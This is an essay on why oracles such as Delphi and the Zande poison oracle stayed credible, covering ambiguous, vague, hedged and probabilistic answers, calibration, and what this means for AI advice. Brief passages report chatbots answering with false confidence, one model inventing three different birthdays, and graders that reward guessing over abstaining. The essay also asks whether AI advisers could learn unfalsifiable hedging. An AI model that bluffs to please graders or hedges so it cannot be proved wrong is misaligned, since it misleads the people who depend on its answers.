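# Why oracles stayed credible, and what ambiguity means for AI advice

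## Oracles, vague answers and calibration: the ideas needed

An oracle is an institution or procedure that people consult for answers and credit with more than ordinary knowledge. In ancient Greece, people travelled great distances to question Apollo's priestess at Delphi. In the 1920s, the Azande of Sudan still settled accusations of adultery and witchcraft by poisoning a chicken and seeing whether it survived. A familiar explanation of how such oracles kept their authority for generations is that their answers were too ambiguous for anyone to prove wrong. If that is right, AI advisers might also learn to give ambiguous answers, since nobody can show that a chatbot is mistaken if it never commits to a claim.

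*Divination* (Hong, 2025) explains that diviners' interpretations are often vague and ambiguous enough to be difficult to falsify. The standard example is Delphi's reply to King Croesus that a great empire would fall. The Skeptic's Dictionary gives a popular version of this explanation in its entry *oracle (prophecy, revelation)*: an enigmatic statement is more likely to be accurate under some reading than a precise one such as "Socrates has seven toes".

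Oracles are a weaker guide to chatbots than they seem. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied people who treat large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) as all-knowing authorities on personal questions, and so as AI oracles. They say that traditional oracles gave ambiguous answers and left the person who asked to interpret them, while chatbots give specific and confident answers. AI advice may therefore have the opposite fault from the one that people attribute to Delphi.

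Divination is the wider practice to which oracles belong, and Hong distinguishes two senses of the word. In the narrow sense, it means getting information from a divine agent, either directly through an inspired speaker or by reading signs the agent is supposed to have sent. In the broad sense, it covers any customary method of getting information that looks implausible by the standards of present science, so tarot and palm reading count even when no god is involved. The broad sense depends on how a method is supposed to work, regardless of its track record. For example, Hong counts predicting a baby's sex from the mother's age and the month of conception as divination, but not predicting it from the shape of her belly. The second method also does no better than chance, but a biological link is at least conceivable.

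By that test, a chatbot that gets a tax rule wrong is making an error, not practising divination. But some people do use chatbots for divination in the ordinary sense, and *Divination by Prompt* (2026), a study of Chinese social media, describes this use as already conspicuous and growing fast.

### Six kinds of answer

People tend to call any answer that is hard to pin down "ambiguous", which hides differences that matter here. Suppose a farmer asks an adviser, "Will the harvest fail?", and everyone agrees that a harvest has failed when it brings in less than half the usual grain. A plain "yes" is easy to check. Here are six other replies.

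| Kind of answer | Reply | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | "The harvest will not fail because of the rain." | Failure through rain, on either reading; failure through locusts, on one reading only |
| Vague | "The harvest will be poor." | A plainly good harvest; a middling one settles nothing |
| Hedged | "The harvest may well fail." | Nothing |
| Coarse | "A harvest will fail within three years." | Three years without a failure |
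| Probabilistic | "There is a 70% chance that the harvest will fail." | No single harvest, but a long run of such forecasts with far more or far fewer failures than 70% |
| Abstaining | "I don't know." | No harvest, since the reply makes no claim about one |

An ambiguous answer has two or more distinct readings. The reply about the rain can mean that rain will save the crop, or that rain will not be the thing that ruins it. If locusts eat everything, the adviser was wrong on the first reading and can retreat to the second. If floods wash the crop away, both readings are false, so even an ambiguous answer can fail outright. (Strictly, "a great empire will fall" is a different case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) separates ambiguity from under-specification, as when someone with three sisters announces a visit to "one of my sisters": the meaning is clear and a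 detail is missing. Writers on oracles call both ambiguous, and the looser usage does little harm, because in both cases the listener has to supply something that the words leave out.)

A vague answer has no clear boundary between the outcomes that fit it and those that do not. Weighing the grain will not settle whether a harvest one fifth below normal is "poor". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* points to a practical difference from ambiguity. A speaker can clear up an ambiguous word by saying which meaning was intended, but a vague word has no hidden precise meaning to reveal, so the speaker can only propose a cut-off that the word itself never contained, such as the farmer's "less than half the usual grain". That cut-off works because everyone accepted it before the harvest.

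Hedges are words or phrases that weaken a claim, and some weaken it much more than others. A farmer still learns a lot from "almost certainly", but "may" rules nothing out. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who gives the example of confidently forecasting that aliens may attack the Earth tomorrow, a forecast that isn't refuted if they don't. Even an informative hedge can leave the listener unsure what is in doubt. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, give the example "probably March 10, 1879" for Einstein's date of birth, which doesn't show whether the speaker is unsure of the day, the month or the year.

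A coarse answer deals with that by dropping the doubtful detail. In Ellinger and Groh's illustration, a model that answers the Einstein question many times gives conflicting days and months but keeps arriving at 1879, so "1879" is the answer it can support. Coarse answers are safer because, other things being equal, a less specific claim is more likely to be true. Unlike vague answers, they have definite boundaries, so a birth in January 1880 would refute "1879". Chatbots have not always given coarse answers when they should have. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The birthday is in autumn, and "sometime in autumn" would have been a good coarse answer if the model knew the season.

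Probabilistic answers cause more confusion than any other kind because they look as though one event could refute them. Before the US Supreme Court ruled on Obamacare, a prediction market put the chance that the court would strike it down at 75%. The court upheld the law, and a prominent journalist declared the forecast wrong. In *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (Wall Street Journal, 2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner replied that the forecast also implied a 25% chance that the law would survive. One case cannot show whether the forecast was bad or the less likely outcome simply happened.

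The remaining option is to abstain. Abstaining withholds any partial knowledge the adviser has, which is Ellinger and Groh's objection to it, but nobody mistakes it for a prediction.

An answer is unfalsifiable if no outcome the user could observe would show it to be wrong. Of the six replies, only "may well fail" is unfalsifiable and also appears to say something about the harvest. The ambiguous and vague replies are hard to prove wrong, but an outcome far enough from what either one predicts would do so.

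### Calibration

If one harvest cannot test "70%", a series of them can. Say the adviser gives a 70% chance of failure on ten separate occasions, and seven of the ten harvests fail. The adviser's stated confidence matches the share of cases that turned out as stated, and this match is calibration. With only three failures the adviser would look badly overconfident, and with ten out of ten, too timid. (Ten cases are really too few. An adviser whose 70% is exactly right will still see four or fewer failures about one time in twenty.)

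An adviser can be well calibrated without being useful. If harvests fail three years in ten, someone who predicts a 30% chance of failure every year will be calibrated in the long run but will never tell the farmer anything specific to this year. Forecasters therefore also measure resolution, which is how far an adviser's probabilities separate the events that happen from those that do not.

If the adviser instead says "it may well fail" on the same ten occasions and seven harvests fail, we can't judge whether that is a good record, because the adviser gave no figure to compare it with. The phrase would fit two failures if the adviser meant 20%, or eight if the adviser meant 80%.

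That range comes from a real case, which Sherman Kent described in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). An American intelligence estimate of March 1951, which Kent had helped to produce, called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had taken it to mean far lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their figures ran from 20% to 80%. They had approved the sentence without agreeing on what it meant, and no later event could have shown whether it was well judged.

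Kent's remedy was a chart that tied a few expressions to numbers. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6. If an adviser who has accepted the chart calls a hundred events "probable", roughly 63 to 87 of them should happen, which anyone can check. Kent objected to "may well" because it suggests odds without specifying them, which he called fudging.

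### How a chatbot learns to answer

Nobody writes a chatbot's answers in advance, so any habit of hedging or bluffing has to come from its training, which has two main stages.

In pretraining, the developer has a model predict an enormous body of text, typically one word or piece of a word at a time, and adjusts the model to make the words that actually came next more probable. The resulting base model continues text fluently, whether or not what it writes is true. Kalai and colleagues showed mathematically that pretraining produces errors even when the training text contains none. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has barely seen a person's birthday cannot work it out from other people's. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the researchers expect the base model to give false answers for at least a fifth of birthday facts.

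In post-training, the model answers questions, a grader scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The graders may be people, in which case the method is usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or they may be automatic, such as an answer key or a second language model (an LLM judge). How the model answers therefore depends a good deal on what its graders reward. An answer key that gives a point for a correct reply and nothing for "I don't know" favours guessing. Human raters may favour qualities other than accuracy.

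### Three ways an answer escapes refutation

The familiar explanation for why oracles stayed credible is entirely about wording. An adviser can avoid being proved wrong by leaving two readings open, using a term without clear boundaries, or hedging until the answer excludes nothing. Leaving out details also works. In a class for Edge (2015), Tetlock described high-status pundits who offer vivid scenarios without giving the conditions, time frame or likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy. Classicists make the same point about oracles that named no date, since believers could keep waiting.

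Whether a prediction can be checked depends on how people agree to read it, as well as on its wording. In *The Truth of Messages from Beyond*, Crosby discusses "It will rain tomorrow", which another scholar had offered as a model of an easily checked prediction. The words do not fix a place, an amount, or even that "rain" means water from the sky, so a believer could count a trip through a car wash. Crosby concludes that no prediction is falsifiable until people share a convention for reading it. This is correct, but some predictions are still harder to reinterpret than others, depending on whether the two sides settled on a reading before the outcome or looked for one afterwards. People who ask about tomorrow's rain normally have a convention already, and the farmer and the adviser had one for "fail".

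Some kinds of question also make an answer hard to disprove, however plainly it is worded. A diviner who predicts that a baby will be a boy will be proved right or wrong within months. A diviner who blames a death on a particular neighbour's witchcraft is just as definite, but no observation can show that the answer is wrong. Answers to many of the questions that Cheng and colleagues examine are uncheckable for a different reason. The answer to "Is this relationship right for me?" depends on the asker's values and on a life that will keep changing, so a chatbot can answer with complete confidence and never be proved wrong.

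People can also rescue a clear answer to a checkable question by making excuses afterwards. They accept that something went wrong but put the blame elsewhere. Crosby's summary of the scholarship on Greek oracles includes the excuses that the consultant misread the message, the priestess lacked skill or the delegates were corrupt. Among the Azande, people might blame a broken taboo, angry ghosts or the wrong variety of poison, according to Espírito Santo's *Divination* (2019). The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard called these explanations secondary elaborations.

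Believers may also decide that the prediction came true after all. Crosby retells how the leader of a religious group announced a destructive earthquake for 18 June 1974, "before or after" eight in the morning. Apart from the odd phrase about the hour, the prediction was very clear. Members stockpiled supplies and sold possessions. No earthquake came, and those who stayed in the group concluded that God had diverted it into the leader's own body.

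## Were Delphi's answers ambiguous?

The oracle at Delphi was a woman called the Pythia. The Greeks believed that the god Apollo answered questions through her. No complete ancient account of a consultation survives, so Michael Scott, in *Delphi* (2014), pieces the procedure together from inscriptions and authors who lived centuries apart.

The Pythia took questions one day a month, nine months a year, since Apollo was supposed to be away in winter. That morning she bathed in a spring while priests sprinkled cold water on a goat. If the goat shivered, the god was willing to answer, and the priests sacrificed it. Visitors then queued in a fixed order: Delphians, Greeks whose city or tribe belonged to the sanctuary's governing council, other Greeks, and finally foreigners. Only men could enter the inner part of the temple to ask.

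Each man paid by buying a sacrificial cake. Under an agreement of 402 BC, the city of Phaselis in Asia Minor owed seven drachmas and two obols for an official question, and a private citizen of Phaselis owed four obols. Four obols was about two days' pay for an Athenian juryman, and the visitor also had to pay for the journey and lost income while he was away. After another sacrifice indoors, the visitor or a priest asked the Pythia the question as she sat on a tripod.

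The evidence counts against the popular picture that the Pythia raved under the influence of fumes from a chasm and priests turned her babble into verse, which would make the priests responsible for any ambiguity. Scott points out that nobody mentions a chasm before the first century BC. Plutarch, who served as a priest at Delphi in the first century AD, wrote that the Pythia was calm after a session. Geologists revived the fumes theory in 2001 by proposing that ethylene seeped up beneath the temple, but Flower (2018), in *Understanding Delphi Through Tibet*, judges that later work has convincingly refuted them.

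The priests' role is harder to settle, because no ancient source makes clear whether they wrote down, polished or invented the replies. Many of the replies in Greek literature are in hexameters, the metre of Homer, and Plutarch's Pythia had grown up in a poor peasant home, so many scholars doubt that she could have composed them. Others think she could. Flower quotes the classicist Hugh Lloyd-Jones, who thought improvising hexameters was easier than people imagine, given practice. Deliberate ambiguity is more plausible if priests had time to draft the replies, since a woman answering aloud on the spot would have found it much harder to build in a double meaning.

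### Croesus and the great empire

The famous example comes from the historian Herodotus, who wrote about a century after the events. Croesus, king of Lydia in what is now western Turkey, was thinking of attacking Persia and wanted advice he could trust, so he first tested the oracles. He sent envoys to several shrines to ask, on the hundredth day after they set out, what he was doing at that moment. He was boiling a tortoise and a lamb together in a bronze pot, which he had chosen because nobody would guess it. Delphi's reply mentioned the tortoise, the lamb and the bronze.

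Whether or not it happened, the story that made Delphi famous for ambiguity oddly opens with an answer that is very specific and easy to check.

Croesus sent lavish gifts and asked about the war. The Pythia replied that if he attacked the Persians he would destroy a great empire. He took this to mean the Persian empire, and on that reading she had predicted his victory. On the other reading, she had predicted that he would lose his own kingdom. The two readings cover both decisive results, but they leave out a draw. Herodotus says that the first battle was indecisive, and if the two kings had made peace at that point, both empires would have survived and neither reading would have come true. (A believer could still have waited for a later war, because the reply gave no date.)

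Croesus also asked how long his reign would last, and the oracle told him he had nothing to fear until a mule became king of the Medes. Taken literally, this meant he would always be safe. But "mule" could also mean Cyrus, the Persian king, because a mule has parents of two different kinds and Cyrus had a Persian father and a Median mother. Cyrus already ruled the Medes, so on this reading Croesus was already in danger.

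After Cyrus conquered Lydia in 546 BC, Croesus sent to Delphi to complain. According to Herodotus, the Pythia answered that he should have sent again to ask which empire the god meant, and that he had also misunderstood the prophecy about the mule. She added that Apollo had delayed the fall of Lydia by three years but could not cancel fate. This answered a separate complaint, that the god had let down a generous friend. Croesus agreed that the mistake about the prophecies was his own.

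### Did Delphi hedge on purpose?

Some ancient writers thought that oracles were obscure because obscurity was safe. In a satire by Lucian, who wrote in the second century AD, a minor god tells Apollo that his replies are so riddling that people need another Apollo to interpret them. As Kindt (2008) explains in *Oracular Ambiguity as a Mediation Triple*, the joke is that Apollo uses ambiguity to hide the emptiness of his prophecies and to avoid being proved wrong. Aristotle had already argued in his *Rhetoric*, with the Croesus oracle as his example, that soothsayers speak in generalities because general claims are safer. A player who guesses "odd" or "even" will be right more often than one who names the exact number, and it is safer to say that something will happen than to say when.

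Modern scholars took up the same idea. Roland Crahay called it *obscurité diplomatique*, obscure language chosen to fit whatever happened, although he did not think obscurity proved a reply genuine. Herbert Parke and Donald Wormell, who published a large catalogue of Delphic replies in 1956, wrote that "generalities and vagueness" let the people giving the oracles protect themselves.

Before Sparta attacked the city of Tegea, the Pythia told the Spartans that she would give them Tegea as a dance floor to tread and a plain to measure out with a line. They marched off with shackles for their prisoners, lost the battle, and had to measure out the plain as forced labourers, wearing those same shackles. On Parke and Wormell's interpretation, the reply had sounded like a promise of victory, but its figurative language later allowed another reading.

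Rodkey (2015), in *Herodotean oracles*, objects that few replies have the kind of ambiguity this theory needs. The reply about the great empire fits victory and defeat equally well, but it is hard to think of a second convincing solution to the one about the mule. Most of the ambiguous oracles in Herodotus use oddly specific images that fit only a narrow range of events.

Kindt similarly argues that an obscure oracle allowed very few readings, and that its fulfilment was often too far-fetched for anyone at Delphi to have planned. In one of her examples, the oracle had promised the Spartan king Cleomenes that he would take Argos. He set fire to a grove where some of the Argive soldiers had taken refuge, learned that it belonged to a hero also called Argos, and realised that this was the only Argos he would take. The promise could refer to either the city or the grove, and it would have been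 false on both readings if the Argives had beaten him in the field.

I think this is strong evidence against deliberate hedging. A priest who wanted to be safe would choose words that covered the obvious outcomes, as the reply to Croesus did, rather than rely on a coincidence of names he couldn't foresee.

The possible readings may not always have been few. In a story from Kindt's *Revisiting Delphi*, an oracle tells the Spartan Phalanthus that he will win a territory and a city when he sees rain fall from a cloudless sky. After several failures, he lays his head in his wife's lap in despair, and her tears fall on him. Her name, Aethra, means "Clear Sky", and that night he captures Tarentum. Nobody would have listed a wife's tears among the possible readings beforehand. An oracle like this did rule out most events, but with no deadline and no agreed interpretation, a believer could keep looking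 for an event that fitted.

Plutarch also wrote that the oracle's earlier answers were obscure because powerful men consulted it then, and roundabout language protected the Pythia from them. That is a reason to soften bad news rather than to avoid being proved wrong. A tyrant might understand a veiled answer and still find it easier to accept than a blunt one.

By Plutarch's day the replies were more direct. He was a priest and hardly neutral, but he maintained that nobody had yet shown these plainer answers to be false. The oracle was also less busy, with one Pythia where there had once been three. Plutarch's friends argued about why, suggesting that the inspiring breath from the earth had weakened, that Greece had lost population, or that people's morals had driven the gods away. None of the explanations Scott reports is that plainer answers had exposed the oracle's mistakes.

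### What the early records contain

In *The Delphic Oracle* (1978), Joseph Fontenrose reversed the usual argument by treating ambiguity as a sign that no Pythia had given the reply. He first sorted the recorded responses into four classes, mainly by how long after its supposed delivery each was first written down.

| Class | What belongs in it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | Replies first reported by someone alive when the Pythia supposedly gave them | 75 |
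| Quasi-historical | Replies set in historical times but first reported later | 268 |
| Legendary | Replies set in the age of myth, such as one to Agamemnon about the Trojan War | 192, together with the fictitious class |
| Fictitious | Replies that an author invented for a literary work | (included above) |

Fontenrose insisted in a 1979 letter to The New York Review of Books that a "historical" answer is not necessarily a "genuine" one. A contemporary can repeat a false rumour, but their report has had less opportunity to be embellished.

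Fontenrose found that the historical replies were mostly approvals of laws and proposals, especially religious ones, and instructions to perform rites. The exceptions, he wrote, were "safe statements which anybody could make". The riddles belong mainly to the other classes, and he recognised their devices from folktales. For example, a man avoids snakes but is killed by someone with a snake on his shield, a condition that sounds impossible comes true through a pun, or the oracle promises someone "rest", which turns out to mean death.

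Lisa Raphals, a scholar of Greek and Chinese divination, has published a table of Delphic consultations that shows what the historical replies were about. She labels 48 of the 75 replies as concerning cult, meaning matters of worship such as altars, festivals and sacrifices. (Two of the 48 also concern war, and she marks one as uncertain.) Of the rest, seven concern war, seven government or colonies, and six the wellbeing of a city or a person. Four are personal or miscellaneous, and three have no label. Some of the replies outside the cult group are also about worship. For example, the Parians asked which god to sacrifice to for the good of a colony, and Raphals files this under wellbeing.

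Only about a fifth of the quasi-historical replies concern cult. Wars and new colonies together are commoner.

Two of the historical cases fit Fontenrose's description badly. In 431 BC the Spartans asked whether to go to war with Athens. Thucydides reports, with some reserve, that the god promised them victory if they fought with all their strength and said that he would help them. That was a fairly bold prediction, although "with all their strength" would have provided an excuse if they had lost. The second case shows that at least one early report contains a double meaning. According to the orator Lycurgus, speaking about 25 years later, the god told the exiled Athenian politician Callistratus that he would have the benefit of the laws if he went to Athens. He went home, and the Athenians executed him, as the law required.

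A more serious problem is that none of the 75 replies is older than about 440 BC, although Fontenrose himself dated the oracle's beginning to around 750. He rejected almost all the replies attributed to those first three centuries. The classicist Peter Green, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books in 1979, objected that hardly any contemporary reports survive from that period, so Fontenrose's method was bound to discredit the years of Delphi's greatest influence. Perhaps the early Pythias did speak in riddles, but no written record from the time survives.

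Green made this argument most strongly about the Persian invasion of 480 BC. Herodotus says that the Athenians first received a blunt warning to flee. They asked for a better answer and were told that a "wooden wall" would save them. Some took this to mean a barricade on the Acropolis, and others the fleet. The Persians killed the people behind the barricade, and the fleet won at Salamis. The crisis was public and still within living memory when Herodotus wrote, and Fontenrose himself admitted that older Athenians would presumably have recognised a forgery.

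Fontenrose replied that no verifiable response from any oracle, ancient or modern, resembled the ones in Herodotus. He also accused Green of circular reasoning. Green had argued that Delphi misjudged both Croesus and the Persians and then retreated to safer topics, but the evidence for those misjudgements comes from Herodotus, whose reliability was the point in dispute.

Later riddles give us a way to test the two explanations. If the oracle gave up riddles in the fifth century BC, they should disappear from stories set after that, but they don't. The oracle supposedly told the Theban general Epaminondas, who died in 362 BC, to beware of the sea. He stayed off ships and was killed near a wood called "Sea". In another story, it told the emperor Nero, who was about thirty, to beware of the seventy-third year. He felt safe, but soon lost his throne to Galba, who was 73. Both replies are in the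 quasi-historical class, and the one to Nero dates from Plutarch's lifetime, when the oracle's normal style was supposedly direct. This suggests that storytellers were adding riddles, or at least picking out the rare replies that could be turned into riddles.

That doesn't settle what the Pythia said in 600 BC. One early source suggests that her answers could be ambiguous. The philosopher Heraclitus wrote around 500 BC that the god at Delphi neither conceals nor reveals but indicates, which would be an odd description if the oracle had only approved altars.

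Every version of the record is also a tiny and biased sample. The Pythia took questions nine days a year for a thousand years. Even at one question a day, the 75 historical replies would be less than 1% of her 9,000 answers. People had more reason to retell a riddle with a surprising solution than a routine approval, and this kind of selective retelling favours oracles generally. Stone inscriptions have the opposite bias, because a city that had set up a new festival had good reason to display the god's approval publicly, but no comparable reason to display a puzzling answer about a war. So the literary sources probably overstate how often Delphi was ambiguous, and the inscriptions may understate it.

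### Ambiguity as a way of telling stories

Later scholars have been less interested in which replies are authentic. Lisa Maurizio argued in 1997 that every reply that has come down to us is genuine in one sense, because the Greeks accepted it as part of the Delphic tradition. Whether or not a Pythia ever spoke the words, the story can reveal what people believed about gods and human knowledge. (Maurizio is not a sceptic about the riddles themselves. Flower lists her among the scholars who think that the Pythia did give ambiguous replies.)

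Hugh Bowden argues that reading the ambiguity as a trick would spoil the point of stories in which somebody misunderstands a god. Kindt develops this into a general account, based on the Greek idea that gods see past, present and future together while humans see only a little of each. A perfectly clear oracle would erase that difference. An ambiguous one gives people some of the god's knowledge but leaves them to work out what it means, and those who see only what they want to see come to harm.

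This explains why Greeks enjoyed such stories, but the stories may also have protected Delphi's reputation, even if no Pythia ever spoke a riddle. Kindt notes that the prophecy eventually comes true in all but one of them. Herodotus generally blames the person who misread it, which Fontenrose thought unfair because nobody could have guessed that "mule" meant Cyrus. Still, a visitor who had grown up with these stories would have known to blame a prophecy's apparent failure on human misunderstanding rather than on the god.

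The same attitude could make a plain answer puzzling. Chaerephon, a friend of Socrates, asked at Delphi whether anyone was wiser than Socrates, and the answer was no. *Gods Cannot Tell Lies*, by Naerebout and Beerden, starts from Socrates's reaction as Plato describes it. Socrates reasoned that the statement had to be true, because it is against the nature of the gods to lie, so he tried to work out what it could mean.

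### Questions that events could not answer

Another reason Croesus is a poor guide to Delphi is that, according to Scott, people very rarely asked the oracle directly what would happen. Most asked which of two actions would serve them better, or which god to pray to before carrying out a plan. Scott counts the protection these questions gave the oracle as a form of ambiguity, but they protected it even when its answer was perfectly clear.

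Suppose a city asks whether to send out a colony or stay at home, and the Pythia says, "Send the colony." If half the colonists then die of fever, the city still can't tell whether the advice was wrong. The Pythia said only that sending the colony was better than staying at home, and the city never finds out what would have happened at home, where there might have been famine or civil war.

The question about which god to pray to is even safer for the oracle. If the Pythia says "Poseidon" and the ship sinks, her answer has not been proved wrong, because she never said that praying to Poseidon would be enough. Greeks did not think a god had to grant every prayer.

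Approvals make up much of the historical record, and they are the hardest answers to refute. In the fourth century BC the Athenians consulted Delphi about putting up altars to Athena and Ares at Acharnae. If the god approved the altars and the harvest failed after they were built, the failure would not show that the approval was mistaken, since the harvest might have been worse without them. A good harvest would look like a reward. Some requests didn't raise a question of fact at all. When the city of Smyrna asked about declaring a sanctuary of Aphrodite inviolable, it wanted Apollo's consent. A "yes" from his oracle gave that consent, much as a landlord's "yes" allows a tenant to keep a dog.

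So clear wording did the oracle very little harm. In 352 BC the Athenians made sure they would get a clear answer when they were deciding whether to lease out some sacred land at Eleusis. Under a decree that survives, officials were to write the two options on identical pieces of tin, wrap them in wool, shuffle them, and put one in a gold jar and the other in a silver jar. Envoys would then ask the god which jar to follow. The Pythia could not give an ambiguous answer to that, and neither she nor the priests could know which policy they were choosing.

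Fontenrose wrote in his letter that visitors to Dodona, the oracle of Zeus in north-western Greece, received only a yes, a no or the name of a god, determined by lot or something similar. He added that the Greeks esteemed Dodona as highly as Delphi. "Only" is slightly too strong, because some of the lead tablets found at Dodona carry fuller written answers, as Flower notes. But if the Greeks esteemed a largely yes-or-no oracle that highly, and the Azande trusted one too, riddles can't have been essential to an oracle's credibility.

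Visitors to Delphi chose their own questions and sometimes had their own reasons to avoid a risky one, so it doesn't follow that the oracle steered them towards safe topics. As a young man, the Athenian Xenophon wanted to join an expedition led by the Persian prince Cyrus the Younger, and Socrates advised him to consult Delphi first. Xenophon asked which gods he should sacrifice to for a successful journey, and received a clear answer. When he returned, Socrates scolded him for deciding by himself to go and never asking whether he should. But since he had put the question that way, Socrates said, he should do what the god had told him.

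## The Zande poison oracle: clear verdicts and ready excuses

The Azande also chose their own questions, but the oracle they trusted most could answer only by killing a chicken or sparing it. They asked it whether a marriage would be safe, who was making a relative ill, and whether to accept a job from Europeans. Princes asked it what the British district commissioner would do next. In the old courts it replaced evidence, judge and jury, and a husband who accused another man of adultery needed no other proof.

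The main account is Evans-Pritchard's (2005) *Bruxaria, Oráculos e Magia entre os Azande*, the Portuguese edition of a book he first published in 1937 after fieldwork in the 1920s. He watched consultations for months, kept poison for his own household, and ran his affairs by the oracle's verdicts, which he found as satisfactory as any other method he knew.

### A consultation

The poison, *benge*, was a red powder made from a forest creeper. A chemist who examined a sample thought it was related to strychnine. The Azande believed the powder became *benge* only if the people preparing it observed the right taboos, and that otherwise it was mere wood.

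The men met at eight or nine in the morning in the bush beyond the gardens, where they had privacy and a witch would find it harder to interfere. Women almost never took part. Whoever prepared the poison had to avoid sex for five or six days, and fish, elephant meat and two slimy vegetables for three or four, so the operator was often a boy of 12 to 16.

The operator mixed the powder with water on a leaf and squeezed the liquid into a young fowl's beak. Another man, the questioner, then spoke to the poison inside the bird. He explained the case in detail, as if to a prince, and kept repeating two commands: if this is so, kill the fowl; if it is not, spare the fowl. A small bird got two doses and a larger one three, or occasionally four. The operator shook the bird to stir up the poison, dangled it by the legs, and put it on the ground. Some fowls died in convulsions, while others wandered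 off, scratching for food.

The questioner was responsible for any ambiguity. One question could take five or ten minutes, and his skill lay in stating it clearly. He decided beforehand whether the fowl's death would mean "yes" or "no".

Serious matters required a second test on another fowl. The questioner asked whether the first verdict was true and told the poison to confirm it with the opposite result. Here are the possible outcomes for a man accused of adultery, when the questioner has told the poison to kill the first fowl if the man is guilty.

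| First fowl | Second fowl | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dies | Survives | Guilty |
| Survives | Dies | Innocent |
| Dies | Dies | Contradiction, so no verdict |
| Survives | Survives | Contradiction, so no verdict |

The reversal was a sensible precaution, because if a conviction had required two deaths, a batch strong enough to kill every fowl would have convicted everybody. But the reversal could not show that the verdict was true. If each fowl's fate is a coin toss, the four rows are equally likely, and half of all double tests will give a valid verdict by luck. Evans-Pritchard reports that the two results contradicted each other in almost half of double tests. In the two sessions he records question by question, 8 of the 16 fowls died.

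The calculation also works for stronger or weaker poison. If every fowl has the same chance *p* of dying, independently of the others, the two tests agree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 50% when *p* is one half, and only 18% when it is 90%. "Guilty" and "innocent" each have probability *p*(1 − *p*), so anyone who gets a verdict at all has an even chance of acquittal, whatever the strength of the poison. (The mathematician John von Neumann later proposed the same trick for getting fair results from a biased coin.)

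The balance disappears if the second fowl gets less poison, and Evans-Pritchard noticed that Azande sometimes gave it fewer doses because the poison was expensive. If the first fowl then has a 60% chance of dying and the second has a 40% chance, 36% of double tests will convict and 16% will acquit. More than two-thirds of the valid verdicts will be "guilty", even if nobody cheats.

### What a contradiction meant

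At one session the men asked where a man called Bamina should live. According to the oracle, he would die whether he lived in his new home or his old one. It indicated that he would be safe in another settlement, but when the questioner asked whether that was true, the second fowl survived too, which meant "no".

Nobody concluded from the contradiction that the oracle was useless. One man suggested that it was tired, like a chief who had been hearing cases for hours. Another thought it had seen a serious misfortune short of death and was giving Bamina the only warning it could. Mbira argued that a sorcerer was after Bamina, because a witch would not follow someone from home to home. The questioner then asked whether either of two named men was threatening Bamina. A fowl died, meaning "yes", which gave them a reason to suspect the two men, and then the poison ran out.

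Evans-Pritchard lists eight standard explanations for the oracle's failures, his "secondary elaborations". Each relied on something Azande could believe already.

| Explanation | The belief behind it |
|---|---|
| Wrong variety of poison | One kind of creeper kills fowls regardless of the question |
| Broken taboo | Contact with an impure person ruins the poison permanently |
| Witchcraft | A witch can block a question that concerns him |
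| Angry owners of the forest | They can spoil poison that comes from their land |
| Old poison | Long storage weakens it, although many Azande denied this |
| Angry ghosts | They can spoil the poison if a man forgets to give his father a share |
| Sorcery | People can use harmful magic against others |
| Overuse | Poison wears out after two to four uses |

Which excuse Azande used depended on how the oracle had failed. When fresh poison killed every fowl, they suspected the wrong creeper and put the packet away for months to "cool". When it killed none, they usually suspected a broken taboo. When the poison had killed some fowls and spared others that day but the results were contradictory on a single question, the natural explanation was witchcraft, since a witch would want to block only the question about himself. Blaming the forest's owners was a weak excuse that people seldom used, and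 a collector who did so looked as if he was trying to escape responsibility.

In all these explanations, the fault lies with one packet, one person or one question, not with the oracle in general. Witchcraft was an especially useful explanation because Azande saw its effects every day. In *The Notion of Witchcraft explains Unfortunate Events*, a chapter of the same book, Evans-Pritchard gives the example of a granary that collapses on the people sitting in its shade. Azande knew that termites had eaten the supports. Witchcraft explained why it fell while those particular people were underneath. By the same reasoning, witches could also spoil a dose of poison. Even a failed consultation therefore supported the belief in witches, who were the main reason Azande needed an oracle.

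Azande tested packets of poison they suspected. They might tell the poison to kill a fowl if the speaker was going to spear the moon that day, so a dead fowl showed that the packet was corrupt. This was a real check, but only on that packet, and if the fowl was equally likely to live or die, worthless poison would pass half the time.

When a prediction failed later, Azande could also say that the oracle had been right on the day but a witch had intervened since. They seldom needed this explanation. A man who was told that he would die if he built his house in a certain place built it somewhere else, so he never found out whether the warning was true, much like a Greek city that took Delphi's advice about a colony. Reassuring answers were usually safe too, because a healthy young bride, for example, was unlikely to die in the next few years anyway. Azande did not ask whether they would kill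 an antelope tomorrow, which the oracle could easily have got wrong. They asked what people had always asked, and Evans-Pritchard saw no sign that they were deliberately avoiding questions that could expose the oracle's errors.

### Verdicts that nobody compared

Different families' verdicts could also contradict each other, and the way Azande avenged a death made this likely. They believed that every death was a killing. The dead person's relatives made magic against the unknown witch responsible, waited until somebody in the neighbourhood died, and then asked the oracle whether that person was the witch. Because they did not name a culprit first, nobody could prove the oracle wrong by staying healthy.

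Suppose the oracle tells one family that its magic has killed a neighbour. The neighbour's family also consults an oracle and is told that he was the innocent victim of a witch. The two verdicts can't both be right, but each family knows only its own. Zeitlyn points out in *Spiders In and Out of Court* that only the king and the princes who governed his provinces knew both accounts, and they didn't discuss them. Their oracle staff had to keep quiet too. A prince considered revealing his poison oracle's verdicts one of the gravest offences.

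Under the kings, if avengers killed a man as a witch with the king's permission, his relatives were not allowed to say that witchcraft had killed him. If they asked the poison oracle about his death, the king might punish them for ridiculing his own oracle, which had confirmed the man's guilt.

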